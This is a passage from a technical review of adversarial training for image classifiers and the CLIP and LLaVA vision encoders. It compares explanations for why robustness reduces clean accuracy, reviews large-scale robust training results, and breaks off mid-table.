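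$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d} \; \leq \; n \; \leq \; c'\,\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d},$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a 224 by 224 photograph has 150,528, so √d rises from about 55 to 388, a factor of seven. That is only a rough guide to real photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

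Schmidt and colleagues then replaced the normal distributions with values of exactly −1 or +1. One example is still enough for ordinary learning, and it is now enough for robust learning too, because rounding every value to −1 or +1 removes the perturbation. Two tasks can therefore be equally easy for an ordinary classifier but need very different amounts of data for a robust one. This also explains why MNIST is a special case, where adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

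These theorems concern robust accuracy and don't by themselves predict any loss of clean accuracy. In the model with normal distributions, the average of enough training examples gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In the experiments on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, robust accuracy also required more images than clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

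In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain how attacked training images can reduce clean accuracy even when their labels are correct. Suppose the correct weights are 2 for feature a and 0 for feature b. The original training data contains no information about either feature, so a learner that prefers small weights sets both to 0. If we add a correct example in which both features equal 1 and the answer is 2, the smallest weights that fit are 1 and 1. The weight of a has improved, but the weight of b, which was right, is now wrong. If λ_a and λ_b measure how much each feature varies in ordinary data, the error changes from 4λ_a to λ_a + λ_b, so it rises if b varies more than three times as much as a.

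Raghunathan and colleagues also prove a result about complexity for this kind of linear model. If the added examples raise clean error by more than c, then

$$\|\theta^\star\|_2^2 - \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\|_2^2 > \gamma c,$$

where θ* is the correct set of weights, θ̂_std is the set that ordinary training finds, and γ is a positive number that depends on the data. A large loss is therefore possible only when the correct rule is sufficiently more complex than the rule that ordinary training finds. This is the most direct link between complexity and clean-accuracy loss in any of these theorems. But it doesn't guarantee a loss on complex tasks, and "complex" here means having large weights, which may not correspond to a task that people would call hard.

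If limited data causes the loss, more data should eventually remove it. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. They also tried robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and a new network then trains on them adversarially. With 500,000 extra images, the new network's clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 87.3% for adversarial training without them. An ordinary network trained with the same images reached 96.4%, so the accuracy loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The extra images need no human labels, which is consistent with *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, where Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove that unlabelled images can supply much of what robust learning needs.

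However, more data can widen the gap at first. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training went from helping accuracy to hurting it as data was added. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove for two simple models that the gap can widen with more data before it starts to shrink. This could reconcile the results of Tsipras and colleagues with those of Raghunathan and colleagues, if the first group used amounts of data at which the gap was still widening and the second used amounts at which it was shrinking. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also describes cases in which more data improves a robust model's clean accuracy and cases in which it reduces it.

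A shortage of data could therefore make the loss on harder tasks larger or smaller. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy more on a dataset of car models with few photographs of each than on CIFAR-10 if the car dataset is near the peak of the curve, and less if it is well before the peak.

With very little data, adversarial training can even reduce robustness. In a model by Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, one feature determines the label exactly. Its values for the two classes are r apart, and the other features are noise. Adversarial training with radius ε has the same effect as moving the two classes closer together along the useful feature. The classifier then gives that feature less weight relative to the noise, by a factor of

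$$\frac{r - 2\epsilon}{r} .$$

If r is 12 and ε is 4.5, the useful feature keeps a quarter of its relative weight. When there are fewer examples than features, both clean error and error under attack rise as the training radius grows. The increase is larger with more features per example, until ordinary training fails too.

Clarysse and colleagues restrict this result to attacks that directly target the information identifying the class, such as covering part of an object, darkening it or adding motion blur. They confirmed it on small subsets of CIFAR-10 with a black 2 by 2 mask. Changing each pixel by 4/255 is usually a different kind of attack, but it might come close to a directed attack when two classes differ only in a faint detail. That would be another reason for tasks with fine distinctions to lose more accuracy, though Clarysse and colleagues didn't test this.

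### Networks that are too simple

A robust classifier may also have to be more complex than an ordinary one. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019), each input contains a string of zeros and ones, z, and one extra number:

$$x = (\epsilon\, g(z),\; z), \qquad y = g(z).$$

Here g is a function that is very hard to compute. An ordinary classifier doesn't need to compute it, because it can read the answer from the extra number. But an attacker with radius ε can erase that number while leaving the string readable, so a robust classifier has to compute g, which may take exponentially longer. Any classifier too simple to compute g can only guess once the number is erased.

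This gives the clearest prediction about hard tasks, which is that the loss should be largest where an ordinary network uses a fragile shortcut and the task is very hard without it. In photographs, the shortcut might be a faint texture that happens to distinguish two makes of car. Again, the loss can be large even when ordinary accuracy is high. Nakkiran shows only that such tasks can exist, and doesn't test whether recognizing fine-grained classes or reading text is one of them.

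Evidence about network size is mixed. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training failed on their smallest networks. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a larger network lost less accuracy on cats but not on dogs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models tend to be more robust to gradient-based attacks, although some simpler models did better against an attack that uses only the model's scores.

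Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that capacity is the main problem, because deep networks can memorize attacked images and random labels. The 93% accuracy on attacked training images supports their view, at least for CIFAR-10. But memorizing the 50,000 training images may take much less capacity than classifying every possible image robustly.

Even a large enough network may not learn the robust solution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial dataset with simple and complex features. At small radii, adversarially trained networks relied only on the simple features. At a radius too large for those features alone, a fully robust classifier was known to exist, but it had to use the complex features too. Ordinary adversarial training failed to find it on this harder version of the task, and accuracy was 50% on both clean and attacked inputs.

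### Telling the explanations apart

Since these explanations can all produce a larger loss on harder tasks, the pattern alone doesn't show which is right. They differ in what should reduce the loss:

| Cause of the loss | Tasks that should lose most | Effect of much more data | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few reliable features | Those with few cues that survive an attack | Loss remains | Loss remains |
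| Too few examples | Those with a complex rule and limited data | Loss eventually shrinks | No clear prediction |
| Too little capacity | Those that are very hard without fragile shortcuts | Loss remains | Loss shrinks |

The evidence for fine-grained tasks comes mostly from CLIP and partly supports data as the explanation. Fine-tuning on web images instead of ImageNet greatly reduced the accuracy loss in identifying car models, but it also changed the subjects of the images and the training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

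A more direct experiment would use one set of car photographs with two sets of labels, one for the manufacturer and one for the exact model. Researchers could train ordinary and robust networks on each set of labels at a fixed radius, varying the number of photographs and the network size separately. If robust training still reduced accuracy more for exact models than for manufacturers, even with the most photographs and the largest network, the most likely explanation would be that the attack destroys the details that distinguish one model from another. Identifying those details would require further work.

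## What visual information do robust models give up?

Robust models seem to lose mainly faint contrasts and fine detail, and rely more on the overall shape of objects. Researchers have suggested that training against attacks may teach a model to ignore changes that matter, push it towards coarse patterns, or leave it room for fewer features. The evidence is good for broad object classes, but nobody has traced the accuracy losses in recognizing text or car models to a particular missing detail.

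### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the radius alters the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when this assumption fails. Let O(x) be the label that people would give an image x, and let ⊥ mean that they recognize no class in it. For an image with correct label y, the smallest change that matters has size

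$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : O(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \}.$$

A model that gives the same answer everywhere within a larger radius than this must be wrong about the changed image. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. A smaller radius avoids the problem, but then larger changes that people would consider meaningless can still fool the model. A distance measure that matched human judgement would remove the conflict, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

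They tested the idea on MNIST, where models can withstand unusually large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed perturbation radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.4 (102/255), 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. The table shows how often three models agreed with people's labels for the successfully altered digits.

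| Model | Unaltered digits | Altered within 0.3 | Altered within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a different robust design | 99% | 0% | 8% |

Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii and found that those trained at larger radii agreed less with people about how to label the altered images. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than an ordinary network, so the excessive invariance extended well beyond the training radius. Another model was mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy at a radius of 0.4, yet it agreed with people on only about 60% of the automatic alterations and 12% of the handmade ones. Both results can hold because the proof assumes that altered images keep their original labels.

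All three models in the table labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly, so excessive invariance need not reduce clean accuracy. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and the test set may contain no images that would expose the problem. Models can also do well with crude cues, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8. Excessive invariance would probably reduce clean accuracy more on a dataset of car models, where many ordinary photographs of different classes look nearly the same.

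The MNIST radii are also about twenty times larger than the 4/255 typically used for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, an attacker can probably remove only faint details.

### Why thin strokes are more exposed

Suppose that one stroke of a letter covers 20 pixels and a road sign covers 10,000, and that both differ from their backgrounds by 70 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each pixel has three colour values, so erasing the stroke and the sign takes ℓ2 changes of

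$$\tfrac{70}{255}\sqrt{60} \approx 2.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{70}{255}\sqrt{30{,}000} \approx 47.5.$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 3 can remove the stroke but can only reduce the sign's contrast from 70 to about 66. The same reasoning applies to any small object.

TeCoA and FARE use the ℓ∞ distance, which limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a feature's size alone doesn't affect whether an attacker can erase it. At 4/255, the attacker can lighten a dark stroke by 4 and darken its background by 4, which removes a contrast of 8 but not one of 70. Thin strokes are still at risk because large photographs have to be shrunk before they enter the encoder. If a photograph 2,240 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, each new pixel is roughly the average of a 10 by 10 block. A stroke one pixel wide fills a tenth of each block it crosses, so its contrast falls from 70 to 7, which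 the attacker can erase. The middle of the sign still has a contrast of 70 after shrinking, and at least 62 after the attack.

An encoder that fully withstands this attack has to produce nearly the same features with and without the stroke, even when there is no attack. This could explain some of the accuracy that LLaVA loses on TextVQA, but probably not all of it. A black stroke on white would still have a contrast of about 25 after shrinking, which is too much for a 4/255 perturbation to erase. Excessive invariance could explain losses on such high-contrast text only if the invariance extends beyond the training radius, as it did on MNIST.

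### Coarse patterns instead of fine ones

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency patterns carry textures, sharp edges and thin lines. Researchers can remove some of these frequencies and measure how much a network's accuracy changes.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks trained only on low-frequency versions of the images. As higher frequencies were restored to the test images, the ordinary networks kept improving, but the networks trained on low frequencies soon stopped improving. The study concludes that adversarially trained networks also depend mainly on low frequencies. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) reaches the same conclusion,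 and *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) argues that adversarially trained networks are more robust but less accurate because they underuse high frequencies.

However, ignoring fine detail does not make a network robust. The networks trained only on low frequencies had no resistance to 20-step PGD. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) also found that an ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every frequency, so removing high frequencies from its input doesn't protect it. Robust networks must therefore learn something else about the coarse patterns they use.

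*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) linked frequencies to accuracy on unusual images. It tested existing ImageNet networks on modified photographs of 16 broad classes, such as elephants. The table shows some results for two architectures, with robust versions trained at 4/255. In the last test, each image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the score is the share of answers that match the shape.

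| Test images | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, robust | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
| Added noise | 38.0% | 26.3% | 55.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% |
| High frequencies only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 69.8% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 39.8% | 56.1% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
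| Textures replaced | 34.4% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 48.8% | 47.1% |
| Shape against texture | 17.4% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 77.6% |

Ordinary networks often classify by texture, so they may label an elephant with a lion's coat as a lion. Adversarial training made both architectures much more likely to classify by shape. Gavrikov and colleagues' explanation is that textures consist largely of high frequencies, which attacks can easily alter, while a network needs low frequencies to represent shapes.

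They instead attribute the accuracy losses to the mix of frequencies in the training images. An attacked photograph has almost the same mix as the original, so adversarial training trains the network further on ordinary mixes and may make it worse on unusual ones. This fits the losses on noisy and low-contrast images, but it fits some other results less well. The robust ResNet-50 loses 4.6 points on images in false colours, even though their mix is nearly normal, and two networks trained against ℓ2 attacks gain slightly on low-frequency images, whose mix is unusual.

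Excessive invariance may be a simpler explanation for the very large loss on low-contrast images. Reducing a photograph's contrast to 5% shrinks a difference of 100 in pixel value between neighbouring regions to 5, which an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255 could erase. People still recognize about two-thirds of the low-contrast images, so the images retain useful information, but the robust networks cannot use it.

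The robust transformer also loses nearly half its accuracy on images that contain only high frequencies. Different teams trained the two transformers, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. The tests also use broad classes, so they show which cues a robust network relies on but not whether it can still tell apart two similar cars.

### How much less sensitive are robust encoders?

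The noise test that Xing and colleagues ran on CLIP measures sensitivity more directly. For an image x with embedding φ(x) and random noise n, the result is

$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x + n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|} .$$

For the original CLIP, an image counts as suspiciously stable if noise of up to 4/255 moves its embedding by less than 20% of the embedding's length. An ordinary photograph's embedding should therefore move by at least about that much. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this movement by orders of magnitude, so an embedding that used to move by 20% of its length might move by only 0.2%.

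Their defence gives a second, indirect measure of sensitivity. It alters an attacked image again to move its embedding away from where the attacker put it, which works best if the embedding still responds to small changes. The defence raised average accuracy under attack by 36.5 points with the original CLIP, 13.9 with FARE and 2.5 with TeCoA. The three encoders rank in the same order on clean accuracy, which fits the idea that lower sensitivity reduces accuracy. But FARE and TeCoA, the fine-tuned encoders, were already more accurate under attack, so they also had less room to improve.

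Neither measure shows that the encoders have lost useful detail. An ideal encoder would ignore random noise, which contains nothing worth encoding. The formula also compares the movement with the embedding's length, not with the distance between classes. If noise moves the embeddings a tenth as far as before, but the distance between two car models has also shrunk to a tenth, the cars are as easy to tell apart under noise as they were. Dividing by the distance between similar classes would better measure what the encoder has lost.

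### Features that share space

Another account concerns how networks store information. A layer of a network describes an image as a list of numbers. Researchers call the properties it represents, such as stripes or a curved edge, features, and often treat each one as a direction in the space of those lists. A list of 512 numbers allows only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly and only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

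Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this overlap is a major cause of adversarial examples. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph activates few of these features, so the overlap hardly matters. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "dog", which might be as much as a real dog would add.

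One test of this used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were made active less often, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

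Real networks are harder to test because nobody can count their features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of an ordinarily trained one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because other changes might also make the activity easier to rebuild.

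*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides further evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability. When a small artificial network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the network less robust. In vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes it did not target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be the only cause. They also found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, lay closer together, which may make them harder to defend.

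### Does less overlap mean fewer useful features?

If adversarial training reduces the overlap between features by discarding some of them, accuracy could fall most on tasks that need many fine distinctions. Gorton and Lewis suggest a loss of this kind, but their suggestion assumes that superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples. They did not test whether robust networks lack features that harder tasks need.

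*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which features disappear in similar small networks. Elimadi used 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that were 30 times smaller. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, including two in which ordinary networks dropped none. The design almost guarantees this result, because the attack was large enough that it could overwhelm any weak feature. Its size was 10% of the average input's length, which is close to 1 even in the setting with the fewest active features, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The weak features are therefore more like the thin stroke than like the many subtle but clear details in a photograph.

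A network can also reduce overlap without discarding anything, by spreading its features over more dimensions. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) measured how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in the last-layer features of a ResNet-18. The count was 12 for an ordinary network and 143 for an adversarially trained one. This measures dimensions in use, not the number of features, so it doesn't contradict Elimadi, but it suggests that robust networks may reduce overlap partly by using more dimensions.

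The closest evidence on task difficulty comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which reports that adversarial training increases the effective number of features when a task is easy for the network's size and reduces it when the task is complex for that size. This supports the idea that robust networks run short of features on harder tasks. However, the pattern has exceptions, and the study leaves several results unexplained. For example, small networks sometimes used fewer features for two classes than for three.

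*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also found fewer active features in a robust language model than in the standard model, 26% fewer on one task and 36% fewer on another. These counts are autoencoder estimates and the model processes text, so the result is weak evidence about images. None of these studies links a missing feature to a misclassified street sign or car, so it is still a conjecture that robust models have too few features for such tasks.

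### Seeing more as people do

Using fewer features might even help a network if the remaining ones are better. The shift from texture to shape makes robust networks more like people, and their mistakes are more like people's too. Gavrikov and colleagues measured error consistency, the extent to which a network and a person get the same images wrong. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised it from 17.9% to 24.7% for ResNet-50 and from 19.5% to 24.1% for the transformer.

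People also often find a robust network's gradients easier to interpret, because the pixels that most affect its answer trace recognizable parts of the object. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* suggests that the gradients may look meaningful simply because they favour low frequencies, so their appearance need not mean that the network has captured more of what people see.

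Adversarial training is most likely to help on tasks where the outline identifies the object and the texture is missing or misleading. Both robust networks in the table did better on silhouettes, although the transformer gained only about two points. The ResNet-50 also did better when the textures were replaced, while the transformer did worse. Neither improved on sketches. CLIP's results are similarly mixed, since the robust encoders lost relatively little accuracy on drawings of ImageNet classes but much more on textures.

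A preference for shape may help little with reading and fine-grained recognition if the network can't make out small shapes. Robust networks have become more like people in preferring shape, but not in seeing faint and fine detail. People recognized 66% of the low-contrast images and 46% of the high-frequency ones, while the robust ResNet-50 recognized 29% and 31%.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

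The explanations predict accuracy losses under different conditions, so researchers could test them with artificial pictures of symbols that differ only by a small mark, such as the bar that turns an O into a Q. They would vary the mark's contrast and width, the number of symbols to learn, and the size of the network. For each combination, they would train an ordinary network and a robust one on the same pictures, using attacks at 4/255 to train the robust one, and compare their clean accuracy.

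| Explanation | What should matter most | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive invariance | The mark's contrast | Rises sharply when the contrast falls below about 8, whatever the mark's width |
| Reliance on low frequencies | The mark's width | Larger for thin marks, even in black on white |
| Too few features | The number of symbols relative to the network's size | Grows with more symbols and shrinks in larger networks, even when the marks are easy to see |

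All three effects could occur together, so the experiment would need to vary these properties independently. The researchers should also train a simple classifier on each robust network's features, using clean pictures. If the classifier can identify the mark, the network has kept the information and only its final layer fails to use it. Salman and colleagues' gains on cars and aircraft with fixed robust features show that this is possible, at least for networks with very little robustness.

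*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) removes the high frequencies from an image and gradually restores them to find the lowest cutoff at which a network labels the image correctly. Researchers could use the original CLIP to find this cutoff for real photographs of signs and cars, then test the robust encoders on the unfiltered versions. If reliance on low frequencies explains the loss, the robust encoders should fail most often on the photographs with the highest cutoffs, even among photographs whose important details have the same contrast.

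## Can larger-scale adversarial training remove the loss?

Training CLIP against attacks from the start, on more than a billion captioned web images, avoids most of the accuracy loss that short fine-tuning on ImageNet causes. With such an encoder, LLaVA loses about 2% of its accuracy at reading text, compared with more than a quarter with FARE4. But the new encoder is larger than the ordinary CLIP it replaces and was trained on different images, which may hide part of the loss. Training LLaVA itself against stronger attacks lowers accuracy again, most of all at reading text.

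### Training CLIP with attacks from the start

TeCoA and FARE add a short adversarial stage to an already trained CLIP model. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new vision encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images throughout. The images came from DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion web images. Half of the captions were original and half were synthetic, to give the encoder richer descriptions. They kept the text encoder fixed after training it on clean data.

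For a batch of n images x_i with captions t_i, the main loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}} \right], \qquad s_{ij} = \cos\big(\phi(x_i + \delta_i), \psi(t_j)\big).$$

The first term rewards matching each image to its own caption, the second rewards matching each caption to its own image, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The attack chooses perturbations δ_i that raise this loss, and training then lowers it. TeCoA's loss always compares an image with the same 1,000 class descriptions, whereas this loss compares it with the captions in the batch, which keep changing and may name a car model, a flower or the words on a sign. Training therefore encourages the encoder to keep such details.

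Attacking billions of large images would take too much computation, so training had three stages:

| Stage | Image width in pixels | Attack steps | Radius | Images seen | Estimated share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the compute per image is proportional to the number of patches times the number of passes through the network. On the same assumption, training at full size with four attack steps throughout would have taken almost nine times as much compute. The actual run took about a week on a v4-512 pod of Google's TPU chips.

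The next table compares ΔCLIP with two ordinary encoders and FARE4. The last column shows ΔCLIP's accuracy on 1,000 images from each dataset under a strong attack at 4/255.

| Dataset | CLIP, 336 pixels | OpenCLIP, 224 pixels | FARE4 | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 72.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 89.6% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
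| FGVC Aircraft | 33.3% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
| Flowers | 78.2% | 75.6% | 58.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.6% | 91.9% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.7% | 60.5% | 43.8% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 59.9% | 43.9% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.5% | 23.7% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% | 62.3% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP is more accurate than CLIP on cars and aircraft, the fine-grained classes on which TeCoA lost at least half of CLIP's accuracy. It labels 88% of the cars correctly even under attack. A robust encoder can therefore distinguish car models well, so robustness at this radius does not require the large losses seen after short fine-tuning. But OpenCLIP also beats CLIP on cars by ten points without adversarial training, so ΔCLIP's advantage on cars probably comes from its web data.

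The training data may also explain ΔCLIP's worst result among the familiar classes. ΔCLIP is 31 points behind CLIP on ImageNet-A, but OpenCLIP is equally far behind. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data tends to produce unusually good results on this dataset. Still, ΔCLIP has a larger network and a higher resolution than OpenCLIP, and higher resolution helps on ImageNet-A. An ordinary encoder with the same advantages would probably do better than ΔCLIP's 46%, so adversarial training may have reduced accuracy on these difficult photographs.

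Differences in training data don't explain the loss on satellite images as well. Both ordinary encoders score about 62% on EuroSAT, while ΔCLIP scores 38%, and its accuracy under attack is below the 10% expected from guessing. This may be because types of land use differ mainly in faint textures, which robust encoders tend to ignore, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### The new encoder inside LLaVA

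Wang and colleagues then trained a LLaVA, which they call ΔLLaVA, on ΔCLIP's features with the standard LLaVA-1.5 recipe and clean images. ΔLLaVA and the ordinary LLaVA it is compared with both take 336-pixel images, so this comparison avoids the resolution mismatch that inflated FARE4's losses.

| Benchmark | LLaVA with CLIP | ΔLLaVA | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 | 61.8 | 0% |
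| VQAv2 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 1% |
| POPE (F1) | 85.9 | 84.8 | 1% |
| TextVQA | 46.1 | 45.1 | 2% |
| ScienceQA with images | 69.6 | 68.0 | 2% |
| VizWiz | 54.1 | 52.2 | 4% |
| MME (perception part) | 1,511.3 | 1,441.5 | 5% |

The loss on multi-step GQA questions has almost vanished, and the loss on TextVQA is only one point. Wang and colleagues describe their models as robust with little to no loss of clean accuracy, and these scores largely support this. The adjusted drops on two benchmarks support it less well. On MME, ΔLLaVA loses 9% of the ordinary model's advantage over random guessing. On ScienceQA, it loses 1.6 points, which is 29% of the benefit of seeing the images, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

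ΔLLaVA also scores lower than the FARE4 version on VizWiz (52.2 compared with 55.4), but higher on all the other benchmarks. This fits the earlier suspicion that a higher VizWiz score doesn't necessarily mean better vision.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet afterwards

Before ΔCLIP, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for training robust encoders on web-scale data. AdvXL first trains for a long time on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. For web images, it compares the vision encoder's output with captions encoded by a frozen CLIP text encoder, much as ΔCLIP does.

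They tested the schedule on a base-size transformer trained only on ImageNet. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels during the long first stage cut that stage's computation by three-quarters, and the finished network lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy (from 75.5% to 73.0%) and 2.0 points of robust accuracy. Increasing the attack from one step to three in the first stage left robust accuracy at 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.8%, so strong attacks were useful only near the end. Without the second stage, the network reached 68.5% on clean images and 39.3% under attack.

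The largest AdvXL network, which has a billion parameters, was pretrained on DataComp-1B and adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. It reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11 points above the best network on RobustBench's list. Wang, Li and colleagues report its clean accuracy as 83.9% in their published list of models, about five points above the RobustBench network's. On ImageNet alone, larger-scale training improved both clean and robust accuracy.

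Malik and colleagues put AdvXL encoders into LLaVA and found that fine-tuning the encoder on ImageNet had greatly lowered LLaVA's scores. They tested an H-size encoder, the same size as ΔCLIP, after web-scale pretraining alone (AdvXLCLIP-H) and after further adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet (AdvXL-H). They also tested AdvXLCLIP-L, a pretrained encoder the same size as CLIP. All scores are for clean images, and the last column compares the two H-size encoders.

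| Benchmark | CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-H | AdvXL-H | Relative drop after ImageNet stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 53.80 | 54.92 | 51.16 | 7% |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.30 | 120.31 | 122.66 | 106.33 | 13% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 79.37 | 71.89 | 77.36 | 59.46 | 23% |
| TextVQA | 42.86 | 38.98 | 42.26 | 20.96 | 50% |

After web-scale pretraining, the H-size encoder reads text about as well as CLIP. The ImageNet stage then removes half of that accuracy, but only 7% of the accuracy on questions that need outside knowledge. The exact size of the drop in text-reading accuracy is uncertain, because the earlier *Robust-LLaVA* study reported 25.1% for AdvXL-H on TextVQA instead of 21.0%, but the loss is very large with either figure.

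Neither study tested a control copy of AdvXLCLIP-H fine-tuned on ImageNet without attacks. If that copy also lost half its accuracy on TextVQA, the narrow data would be responsible. If it lost much less, the attacks would also be responsible, either directly or because they make narrow data more harmful.

The scores under attack suggest that the loss came from the ImageNet data rather than from a trade-off for robustness. After the ImageNet stage, LLaVA's accuracy under attack at 4/255 fell from 32.1% to 14.9% on TextVQA and from 46.5% to 39.4% on OK-VQA. It should have risen if the encoder had lost detail in exchange for more robustness. The encoder was already robust before this stage, and training on ImageNet's labels did almost nothing to preserve its ability to read text. The stage may have improved robustness on ImageNet itself, but that improvement did not carry over to LLaVA.

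The smaller AdvXLCLIP-L does better than the two larger AdvXL encoders that Malik and colleagues tested. They conclude that multimodal adversarial pretraining, on images paired with text, matters more than scale. But the larger encoders also had multimodal pretraining, so the comparison is more direct evidence that what an encoder is trained on last matters.

### Attacking LLaVA during training

A robust encoder still passes some of an attack's effect on to the language model. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues also attacked the images while training LLaVA to answer questions. If y is the correct answer to a question q about image x, their adversarial instruction tuning minimizes

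$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; -\sum_{t} \log p\big(y_t \mid x + \delta,\, q,\, y_{<t}\big).$$

The attack finds a perturbation that makes each correct word unlikely, given the question and the words before it. Training then makes those words more likely. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the model, Δ²LLaVA, one with three attack steps at 4/255 and one with five steps at 8/255. They kept training the encoder during this stage, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate.

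| Benchmark, clean images | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA, 4/255 | Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 | Relative drop from 4/255 to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
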